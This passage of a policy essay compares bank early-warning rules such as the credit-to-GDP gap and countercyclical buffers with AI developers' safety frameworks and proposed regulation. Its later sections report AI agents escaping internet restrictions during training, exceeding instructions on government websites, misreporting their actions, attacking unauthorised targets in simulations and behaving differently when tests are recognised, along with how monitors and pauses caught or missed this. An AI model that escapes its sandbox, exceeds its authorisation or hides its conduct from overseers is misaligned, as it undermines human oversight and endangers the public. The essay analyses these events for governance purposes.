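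This record overstates how well the guide works, because the Committee chose the thresholds using the same crises. The lower threshold depends heavily on the British case. In the third year before the crisis, the gap averaged 2.9 points in Britain and at least 7 points in the other eight very severe cases. A threshold of 3.5 would have worked for those eight, but it would have delayed the British signal by a year.

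The Committee also had to decide what to call a false alarm. The guide would have required extra capital in Germany in the late 1990s, and no full crisis followed, but the Committee points out that German banks came under severe strain soon afterwards. That is a fair defence of the extra capital, but a weaker reason to count the episode as a correct forecast, because the Committee did not include it in its list of crises.

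### Why the rule is only a guide

Regulators must calculate the guide and publish it regularly, but they can set a different buffer if they publicly explain why. The ECB (2019) calls the European version of this "guided discretion". Regulators compare the gap with other evidence, such as property prices, the interest rates banks pay to borrow, and borrowers' ability to meet their payments. The Bank of England, for example, chose 18 core indicators, including the gap.

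Discretion helps when the formula is plainly misleading. The credit-to-GDP gap can open because GDP has collapsed, even if borrowing hasn't grown. It can also close during a long boom because the trend catches up. In the Netherlands the gap signalled trouble from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008.

But officials can also use this freedom to avoid an unpopular decision. The BIS (2014) accepts that a strict rule has advantages here, and that raising the buffer during a recession may meet strong political resistance. It proposes keeping the gap as a benchmark, so that officials who depart from it would need to explain why.

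### Can anyone measure the gap in time?

*The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) compares the US credit-to-GDP gap as officials would have calculated it in each quarter from 1980 to 2010 with the gap for the same quarters calculated from the full data. With the Basel filter, the two estimates had opposite signs 27 percent of the time. The revisions had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, compared with 6.4 for the gap.

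This came mostly from the lack of data after the latest quarter, and hardly at all from corrections to the statistics. If debt has just risen quickly, the formula can't distinguish a temporary boom from a lasting rise until more years have passed.

They then assumed that regulators would act whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its readings so far. Only 40 percent of the quarters that met this test were also in the top tenth in the full data. Even a year later, when banks would have had to hold the extra capital, only 62 percent were. The opposite mistake was rare, since 91 percent of the quarters in the top tenth of the full data had also met the test at the time.

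Acting on the false alarms of 2001 and 2003 would have reduced bank lending. Edge and Meisenzahl estimate that a 2 percent buffer at the end of 2001 would have cut lending by $45 billion to $141 billion, just as the economy was coming out of a recession. The higher figure assumes that banks would also have added a cushion of their own. They did not estimate the benefits, and they accept that regulators using their judgment might not have required the buffer then.

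It is debatable whether these were false alarms. Edge and Meisenzahl judged them by whether credit still looked excessive in the later data, not by whether a crisis followed. The US crisis began in the third quarter of 2007, a little over four years after the 2003 signal and within the five-year limit that Drehmann and Juselius allow. The 2001 signal was nearly six years early, outside that limit. If a regulator had raised the buffer in 2003 and kept it there, banks would have been well protected in 2007.

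The BIS, which hosts the Basel Committee and whose economists developed the gap, replied that the revised figures are the wrong standard. Even if officials could know the final gap in advance, it would predict crises less well than the real-time gap, except less than a year ahead. This makes sense because the full data include the rest of the boom, which raises the trend and makes the early excess look normal. In a comparison of six indicators across 26 countries, the real-time gap was the best single predictor two to five years ahead.

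I think the reply rebuts the claim that revisions make the gap useless, but acting on false alarms still has a cost. The BIS cites studies whose median estimate is that one extra percentage point of required capital lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 percent. If the effect grows in proportion, the full buffer costs about a quarter to half a percent of GDP, which is small next to the cost of a banking crisis.

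Other researchers have found the gap useful but simpler than it looks. Lof and Jylhä (2019), in *Mind the Basel Gap*, showed that it is nearly equivalent to the change in the credit ratio over the previous 16 quarters. The British figures fit this: the ratio rose by 14 points in the four years to early 2003, when the gap was close to zero, and by 31 points in the four years to the third quarter of 2007, when the gap was 14. Giese found that the gap had signalled past British crises in advance and that revisions did not seem to matter much. BIS economists later acknowledged further drawbacks, but the proposed remedies also had problems, according to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*.

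The evidence is weakest for emerging economies, where the gap is barely better than guessing when used to predict crises more than three years ahead. The BIS had at most ten crises there to test it on.

### Raising the buffer before any alarm

Many regulators have since stopped waiting for the gap and set a "positive neutral" buffer, which banks must hold even when risks are neither low nor high. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision supported the idea in 2022, and a growing number of countries have adopted it, according to the Committee's *Basel Committee publishes a range of practices report* (2024). Seventeen European countries had done so by January 2025 (Finadium, *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers*).

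Covid-19 was part of the reason. It threatened banks without any credit boom, so no credit indicator could have warned of it. The Bank of England cut its countercyclical capital buffer from 1 percent to zero in March 2020 and by July 2023 had raised it to 2 percent, its chosen neutral rate. Regulators who had waited for a signal before building a buffer had nothing to release. Authorities reported that the buffer had helped in such shocks, according to MLex's *Countercyclical capital buffers are useful tool for stability, Basel Committee says* (2024), though they were judging their own policy. As of 2025, the United States had never raised its buffer above zero.

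*The importance of being positive* (Herrera-Bravo, Pirovano and Scalone, 2024) found that the economic costs are lower if regulators build the buffer gradually and while banks are profitable. Under the cost-loss rule, a lower cost justifies acting at a lower probability of crisis. The neutral buffer is close to a permanent standard, except that regulators can release it in a crisis.

### Institutions whose tool is the warning

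Some bodies can issue warnings but can't require banks to hold capital. In 2008 the G20 governments asked the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which represents regulators and central banks, to run a joint Early Warning Exercise. The IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023) explains that staff use models, market information and expert opinion to look twice a year for unlikely events that would do great damage. They present their findings to senior officials at the IMF and World Bank's spring and annual meetings, and the IMF follows up on the findings in its regular reviews of countries.

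The IMF (2010) published the methods of the Early Warning Exercise and described its aim as preventing crises and limiting their damage, not forecasting when they would come. Because staff present the findings privately and give no dates, outsiders can't build a track record to judge the warnings by. Brookings' *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise* argues that the exercise has not reached its potential, partly because the two institutions that run it have not made full use of working together.

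The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which the EU created in 2010 to watch the financial system as a whole, has more formal powers. It can send a warning to a government, a national regulator or an EU body, and its board decides case by case whether to publish it. It can also send a recommendation, which, unlike a warning, requires the recipient to report what it has done or justify doing nothing.

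In November 2016 the ESRB published warnings about housing markets and household debt in eight countries. Three years later it judged that six of them, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden, had not done enough, so it followed the warnings with recommendations.

The ESRB sent Germany a warning in 2019 and published a recommendation to it in February 2022. A month before the recommendation was published, the German regulator had announced a buffer of 0.75 percent and a further 2 percent for loans secured on homes. The regulator knew of the ESRB's concerns, but German officials had their own worries about house prices, so it is hard to say how much the warning contributed. In September 2022 the ESRB published its first general warning about the whole EU financial system, asking banks and authorities to prepare for severe shocks. No systemic banking crisis followed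 in the EU, but the warning can't be scored for accuracy because, like the Bank of England's warning about AI borrowing, it gave no date or probability.

### How a warning can cause a run

Financial officials have a reason to keep some warnings private that doesn't apply to weather forecasters, because a public warning could prompt withdrawals that make a bank fail. Banks lend for years but let depositors withdraw at once. Suppose a bank owes depositors £100 and holds loans worth £105, which it can sell quickly only at 76 percent of their value. It must then sell about £1.32 of loans to cover each £1 withdrawn. Once withdrawals exceed about £16, its remaining loans are worth less than its remaining deposits.

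An official warning reaches every depositor at the same time, and each knows that the others have heard it. Even someone who thinks the warning is wrong has reason to withdraw if enough others will, so a false alarm can cause the failure it predicted.

On 26 June 2008 the US senator Charles Schumer published a letter to regulators doubting the soundness of the Californian bank IndyMac. Depositors withdrew about $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, and regulators closed the bank on 11 July. The bank's supervisor blamed Schumer. The Treasury Department's inspector general later found that risky lending had caused the failure and that the run had affected its timing.

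The danger is smaller if banks are stronger before the warning comes. With another £2.50 of capital, the bank in the example could survive withdrawals of £24 instead of £16. When officials announce bad news, they can also announce a remedy, such as emergency loans or a deposit guarantee.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Recurring Issues from IEO Evaluations* notes that the Fund's management was understandably reluctant to share market-sensitive information during crises, and that this limited the board's ability to consider other strategies. Disclosing a warning about an AI model carries less risk of this kind, because believing the warning doesn't make the model dangerous, but it can still help attackers if it reveals too much.

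### The warning the IMF did not give

In early 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office published a report on why the Fund failed to warn of the 2008 crisis. As late as the summer of 2008, the Fund's management was confident that "the US has avoided a hard landing", according to the report as quoted in Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011). The evaluators blamed groupthink, a belief that a major crisis in a large rich country was unlikely, and economic models that paid too little attention to banks.

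The IMF was watching for a different crisis from the one that occurred. Its Independent Evaluation Office says staff concentrated on trade imbalances and a disorderly fall in the dollar, the danger that Roubini and Setser had warned of in 2005, and largely ignored evidence of other risks.

The evaluators also described organisational barriers and political constraints. Staff said there were limits to how far they could criticise the Fund's largest member countries, and some senior staff thought that strongly contrary views could ruin a career. VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama* notes that the Fund's view of the United States stayed close to the Federal Reserve's even when the strains in housing and finance were evident. Baker (2011) says Rajan's 2005 warning, which came from inside the Fund, was effectively ignored.

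A usable indicator existed throughout. Borio and Lowe had published their work on the credit gap in 2002, and by the Basel Committee's later figures the US gap averaged more than 7 points in each of the five years before the crisis. So a good indicator is not enough if nobody has to respond to it. However, the evaluators had the benefit of hindsight, and they describe their ranking of the causes as subjective. Some staff might have given the same cautious advice even if they had been free to say anything, because most economists outside the Fund also missed the crisis.

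The Fund's managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, called the failure a "humbling fact", according to Institutional Investor's *Financial crisis post mortem*. In their reply to the evaluation, IMF staff (2011) pointed to the Early Warning Exercise and other new work, and said the larger challenge was to make sure this work led to frank discussion, "at least in private". Private discussion may make it easier for staff to criticise a powerful government, but it also lets that government ignore the criticism without anyone noticing.

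### What AI regulators could copy

Regulators derived the credit-to-GDP gap thresholds of 2 and 10 percentage points from past crises. AI has no comparable history, but AI companies and regulators can still announce thresholds in advance. An official who raises banks' capital buffer during a popular boom can point to a guide that existed before the boom began. An AI company or regulator that names a dangerous capability level before testing a model has the same protection against pressure to redefine the level once the model reaches it.

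Adjusting a response gradually limits the damage from measurement errors. Between the thresholds, an error of one point in the gap changes the buffer by only about 0.3 percentage points, while under an all-or-nothing rule the same error could impose or remove the whole buffer. Similarly, an AI model near a threshold might get extra testing and monitoring, and one well past it might be released only to approved users.

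Regulators can also release a buffer within a day, which limits the harm from a false alarm. An AI company can likewise end a delay or lift a limit on access if the danger turns out to be small. But once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't take them back, so the case for waiting is strongest before that step.

The buffer's one-year notice is reasonable for credit booms that last several years, but it would be too slow for AI. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it grows about tenfold in a year. Companies would need to have the safeguards ready before a model reached the threshold.

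Basel III also deals with the fear of acting alone, which keeps thresholds too high in the models of AI races. When one country raises its buffer, regulators elsewhere must apply it, up to 2.5 percent, to their own banks' lending in that country. They may require more but not less, so foreign banks can't use a weaker rule to undercut local ones. An AI agreement could apply a country's safety requirements to every company that sells there, wherever it is based, though this would not cover models that companies use only internally.

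The duty to explain inaction would probably help most with the failures that the evaluators found at the IMF. In the year before the crisis, the US gap averaged 11.5 points, above the level at which the guide now suggests a full buffer. If officials had been required to publish their reasons for doing nothing, Rajan and other critics would have had a specific argument to attack, and staff who shared their doubts could have questioned that document instead of accusing a government.

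## How AI companies and governments turn warnings into action

Governments and AI companies have to set rules for AI without any past catastrophes to learn a threshold from. By the time they have good evidence of a danger, the harm may already be done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts with an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The report explains that AI systems are improving quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2026). One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* adds that acting on too little evidence is also risky. An early rule may turn out to be useless, or may commit everyone to a bad approach.

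The cost-loss rule can be extended to cover waiting. Let q be the chance that, if the danger is real, the harm arrives before the evidence does. Someone who waits saves the cost C if the danger turns out not to exist, but with probability q acts too late if it does. If the evidence is reliable when it comes, acting now beats waiting when

$$p>\frac{C}{q\,eL+(1-q)\,C}$$

The measure described earlier costs 0.5 percent of GDP and would halve a loss of 10 percent of GDP. If the harm would always come first (q = 1), the threshold is still 10 percent. It rises to 18 percent if the harm would come first half the time, and to 36 percent if it would come first one time in five.

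Two people can therefore agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe but disagree about acting now, because only one expects clear evidence in time. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect no clear warning, put q close to 1. People who expect danger to grow in small steps put it close to 0. This disagreement matters less when the loss is as large as a hundred years' GDP, since even a q of 5 percent gives a threshold of only 0.2 percent for the same measure.

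### What a company safety framework contains

The companies' main answer to the dilemma is to decide in advance what evidence will make them act. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that they set risk thresholds before any model reaches them, commit to particular safeguards at each threshold, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards are not ready. Such a framework names a dangerous capability, a test for it, a threshold, and the safeguard required once a model crosses that threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other shared features, including conditions for halting development and a promise to test models in a way that does not underestimate their abilities. That promise matters because a tester who makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities can mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

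OpenAI, for example, ties the safeguards it requires to a model's hacking ability. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model rated "High", and during development for a model rated "Critical", even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI makes and oversees these decisions internally. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what to do, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

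Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its framework uses early warning evaluations, with an alert meant to go off before a model reaches one of these levels. This is the same idea as the Basel Committee's lower threshold, which was supposed to give banks two to three years' notice.

Anthropic's policy shows how much can depend on measuring the rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for AI-driven research in the version that took effect in July 2026. A model crosses it when Anthropic sees or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's research work plausibly explains the increase. In its November securities filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. A company can be sued for misleading investors in such a filing,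 so the statement is more credible than an ordinary press release.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, and Cotra concludes that the company has already crossed the threshold. But METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3, so whether Anthropic should act depends on the standard of proof. It should act now if it must do so unless it can show that the speed-up is below two, but it can wait if it has to act only once it is confident that the speed-up exceeds two. A numerical threshold does not settle this unless the company also states how sure it has to be.

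### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had needed. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every previous model, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 could do it. The new safeguards blocked a narrow range of weapons-related answers and made the model's weights harder to steal.

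A company that follows this rule deliberately accepts false alarms. Suppose it adds safeguards whenever the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 5 percent, and it has ten models that each have a 10 percent chance. It will add safeguards to all ten, and on average nine of the alarms will be false. Under the cost-loss rule, this is still the right policy if the safeguards cost less than a tenth of the harm they would prevent. Anthropic's safeguards were a fairly small burden because most users never ask about weapons. The same rule would be much harder to defend if every alarm required a long halt.

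OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Coulton (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company was planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk. In August 2026 it used the words "cannot rule out" about its Astra model and the Critical level. The phrase is weak because nobody can completely rule out anything. One person may use it for a 1 percent chance and another for 30 percent, and outsiders can't tell which. If a company gave the probability, others could check, over a series of models, whether its alarms were right about as often as it expected.

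### Thresholds that change

Companies write their own thresholds, so critics suspect that they move them whenever a model gets close. Some changes fit this suspicion. About a week before Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, criticised the change as a weakening. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Time reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate.

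The changes to its rulebook that OpenAI announced in August 2026 added requirements. The company extended its monitoring to more of its training runs and asked for stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training. The timing also looks suspicious, because the announcement came eleven days after OpenAI first reported that a model might have reached its top level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the rewrite as an admission that the rulebook was out of date.

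A rule written in 2023 for models that nobody had yet built will need revising. People often know most about its flaws when a real model arrives, but that is also when a weaker rule would benefit the company most. Outsiders could more easily tell whether a company was fixing a flaw or serving its own interests if it applied both the old rule and the new one to the next model and published both results. Bank regulators already do something similar when they depart from their guide.

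### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

Several decisions OpenAI made in 2026 show how these rules work. The 7 August signal came from the company's own tests and from expert assessments of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the company's framework required. OpenAI also stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

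Within a month of this signal, on 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further tests had put Astra at the Critical level, the first of its models to reach it. So the August alarm was correct if we take the event to be "the model has the capability". It isn't strong evidence about OpenAI's alarms in general, because there was only one, and OpenAI ran both the test that raised it and the tests that confirmed it. Nobody can know whether a model with this capability would have caused great harm without the delay.

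On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI cited the break-in at Hugging Face and the first results on Astra. It again made the decision alone. The two-week pause was short, but the monitoring OpenAI added continues to take computing power, by its estimate roughly 20 percent of the amount used to run the monitored models.

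The break-in had already happened, so the August pause wasn't a false alarm about whether OpenAI's models could escape. Outsiders can't tell whether two weeks of extra security work prevented another escape, or whether fewer repairs would have been enough. They would need to know which weaknesses the company found during the pause.

The same announcement introduced automated monitors that examine what a model does and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. This is the "cannot rule out" rule again, and it is easy to defend here because a false alarm wastes only a few hours of computing. One weakness is that the monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that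 research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found such reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's aims.

The rule was tested a month later, on 20 September, when an AI agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to the Chinese news report *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), the monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes and staff stepped in three minutes later, but they ended the run only after two and a half hours. Unless staff had suspended it earlier, the run continued for much longer than the August rule allowed.

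IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety argument for the run had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring caught it. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for other gaps. It described the incident as less serious than the earlier break-in.

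*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing several cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The company expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. The pause ended on 1 October. The signal was correct in the narrow sense that the internet restrictions had failed. But OpenAI stopped every major run, not only the one that escaped, in case the others had similar gaps. Publishing what its search found would show whether they did.

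Three days after that announcement, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within what it had been authorised to do and whether it reported its actions accurately.

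Cancelling Astra 6.1 had clear downsides for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news came a day before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He also sees signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which counts against the theory that the cancellation was a publicity stunt. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* recorded the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was probably one or two months.

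It is harder to say whether cancelling GPT-6.1 was a false alarm, because nobody will see what the model would have done in public. Outside testers could still repeat the two tests if OpenAI gave them access, and they could also check the standard the model was judged by. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a poor standard if the predecessor was already unsafe. Jackson reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had just found that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, which did worse on the two tests, but kept GPT-6 Astra on sale.

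### From pausing to asking permission

The September incident led OpenAI to propose that companies be required to document why a major reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI made the proposal in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1. The proposal is modeled on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that engineers already write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI treats this as a goal because nobody yet knows how to make the argument as rigorous for AI.

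OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, turned some warnings into rules. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that training takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. When someone orders a research job to halt, the model's output must stop within 35 seconds.

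The automatic stop is the larger improvement. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so they don't shorten the time people spend deciding whether to give it. In September, staff took far longer than 35 seconds to end the run. An automatic stop also works when staff have seen so many false alarms that they no longer hurry. Its false alarms are easy to count, because people can check the network records to see whether the model really got out.

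The reviews, by contrast, treat every new model as dangerous until somebody shows otherwise, which makes them close to the permanent signal in the table of loss functions. No one will be able to say how many harmless models the reviews delayed. OpenAI still writes the standard, carries out the review and decides whether a model has passed.

### What governments can do

Jackson credits OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 but finds it alarming that a private company made the decision. He argues that the best model on the market brings in a lot of money, and that even if OpenAI keeps acting responsibly, competitors who are behind have every reason not to. The model of competition between AI companies described earlier likewise predicts that each company will set its threshold too high if it has to act alone.

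*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but has not set a threshold. Perplexity measures general ability, much as the credit gap measures borrowing, but nobody can test it against past crises as economists could with the credit gap.

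The European Union has gone furthest towards letting an outsider decide how to respond to a warning. Its AI Act imposes duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet them. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the European Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then test the model. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, it can require the company to reduce the risk, and it can also restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The scientists therefore have a formal way to warn someone with the power to act, which the IMF's staff lacked in 2006.

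The EU rules have also pushed companies to define the event they are trying to prevent. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices meet the EU code and a California law on AI transparency. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the document defines a systemic risk as one where a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. This is much smaller than an AI catastrophe in the sense used here, but it is clear enough for anyone to check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and, unlike the new document, doesn't depend on how much computing power went into a model. A model could therefore trigger one framework's rules and not the other's.

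No US federal official can yet block a model because of a safety test. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies have to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so for a month the companies may have auditors but no agreed minimum to audit against. The accord gives nobody the power to stop a release if an audit goes badly. A few days before the signing, Condon reported, Trump said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes".

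Congress has stronger proposals. Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) described lawmakers working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. By 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, there were three major proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they require:

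- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to others without being told to. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

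The most important difference is how the two systems treat unclear evidence. An ambiguous test lets a model through if the government has to show that the model is dangerous before blocking it, but can hold the model back if the company needs approval first. Requiring approval therefore gives more false alarms and fewer missed dangers, even with the same tests. It makes sense for someone who thinks a dangerous model would probably cause harm before anyone could prove it was dangerous.

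Delays could make either approach ineffective. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR gives, it would grow 32-fold in that time. Regulators would be writing rules in 2027 for models that nobody could test until 2028.

### Compared with bank regulation

Measured against the capital buffer for banks, the companies' frameworks are weakest on outside checking and on explaining decisions.

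| | Capital buffer for banks | AI companies' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Public statistics that anyone can use to recalculate the credit gap | The company's own tests, with some outside testers |
| Threshold | An international committee set it in 2010 | Each company sets its own and can rewrite it |
| Response | Rises gradually with the gap | One or two large steps, with some room in between |
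| Reasons | Regulators publish the guide regularly and explain departures from it | The company explains itself when it chooses to |

OpenAI's actions in August were more gradual than its framework suggests. It let work on Astra continue wherever the new security rules were already in place and stopped the rest, so the size of the pause depended on how much of its system did not yet meet those rules. The decision on GPT-6.1 was all or nothing, though the company could have released the model to a small group of trusted users first. That would have limited the harm from a false alarm but exposed those users to a model known to misreport its actions.

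The difference in published reasons leaves a bigger gap in the record. A bank regulator has to publish the guide even in quiet quarters, so economists can find the times when it signaled danger and officials did nothing. We know about OpenAI's pauses because OpenAI announced them. If a company's tests came close to a threshold and it decided not to act, the public might never hear of it, and nobody could count the decision as a missed warning. A duty to publish every test result near a threshold, with the reasons for the decision, would add these cases to the record.

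Outside evaluators have begun to assess AI companies, but on the companies' terms. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, and publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR reports that Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. The public would also have to trust the judgment of a government evaluator with legal access, but companies could not refuse to give that evaluator the evidence.

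The tests are also becoming less useful. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Testers have to time skilled people on the tasks, and one attempt at a 27-hour task takes more than three working days. According to Newsroom America, METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, where no program can check the answer. Progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to open-ended ones such as choosing a new research direction, where a researcher may not find out for months whether the choice was good.

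A test also loses its value once almost every model passes it. Suppose 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones pass a test. A pass then multiplies the odds of danger by 9. If harmless models improve until 80 percent of them pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. A company that keeps using the test can rule out danger for fewer models, and will either raise more false alarms or loosen its rule. Models can also behave differently because they recognise a test, as GPT-6 Astra often appeared to do in the British simulations. The institute's Robert Kirk still found its behaviour concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked targets it had described as real.

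AI models keep improving while better tests are being built. If a new test takes 3.6 months to prepare, the newest models will by then be able to complete tasks twice as long as the models it was designed for can. When a danger becomes harder to measure in time, the harm is more likely to occur before the evidence arrives, so acting without waiting for that evidence is justified at a lower probability of harm.
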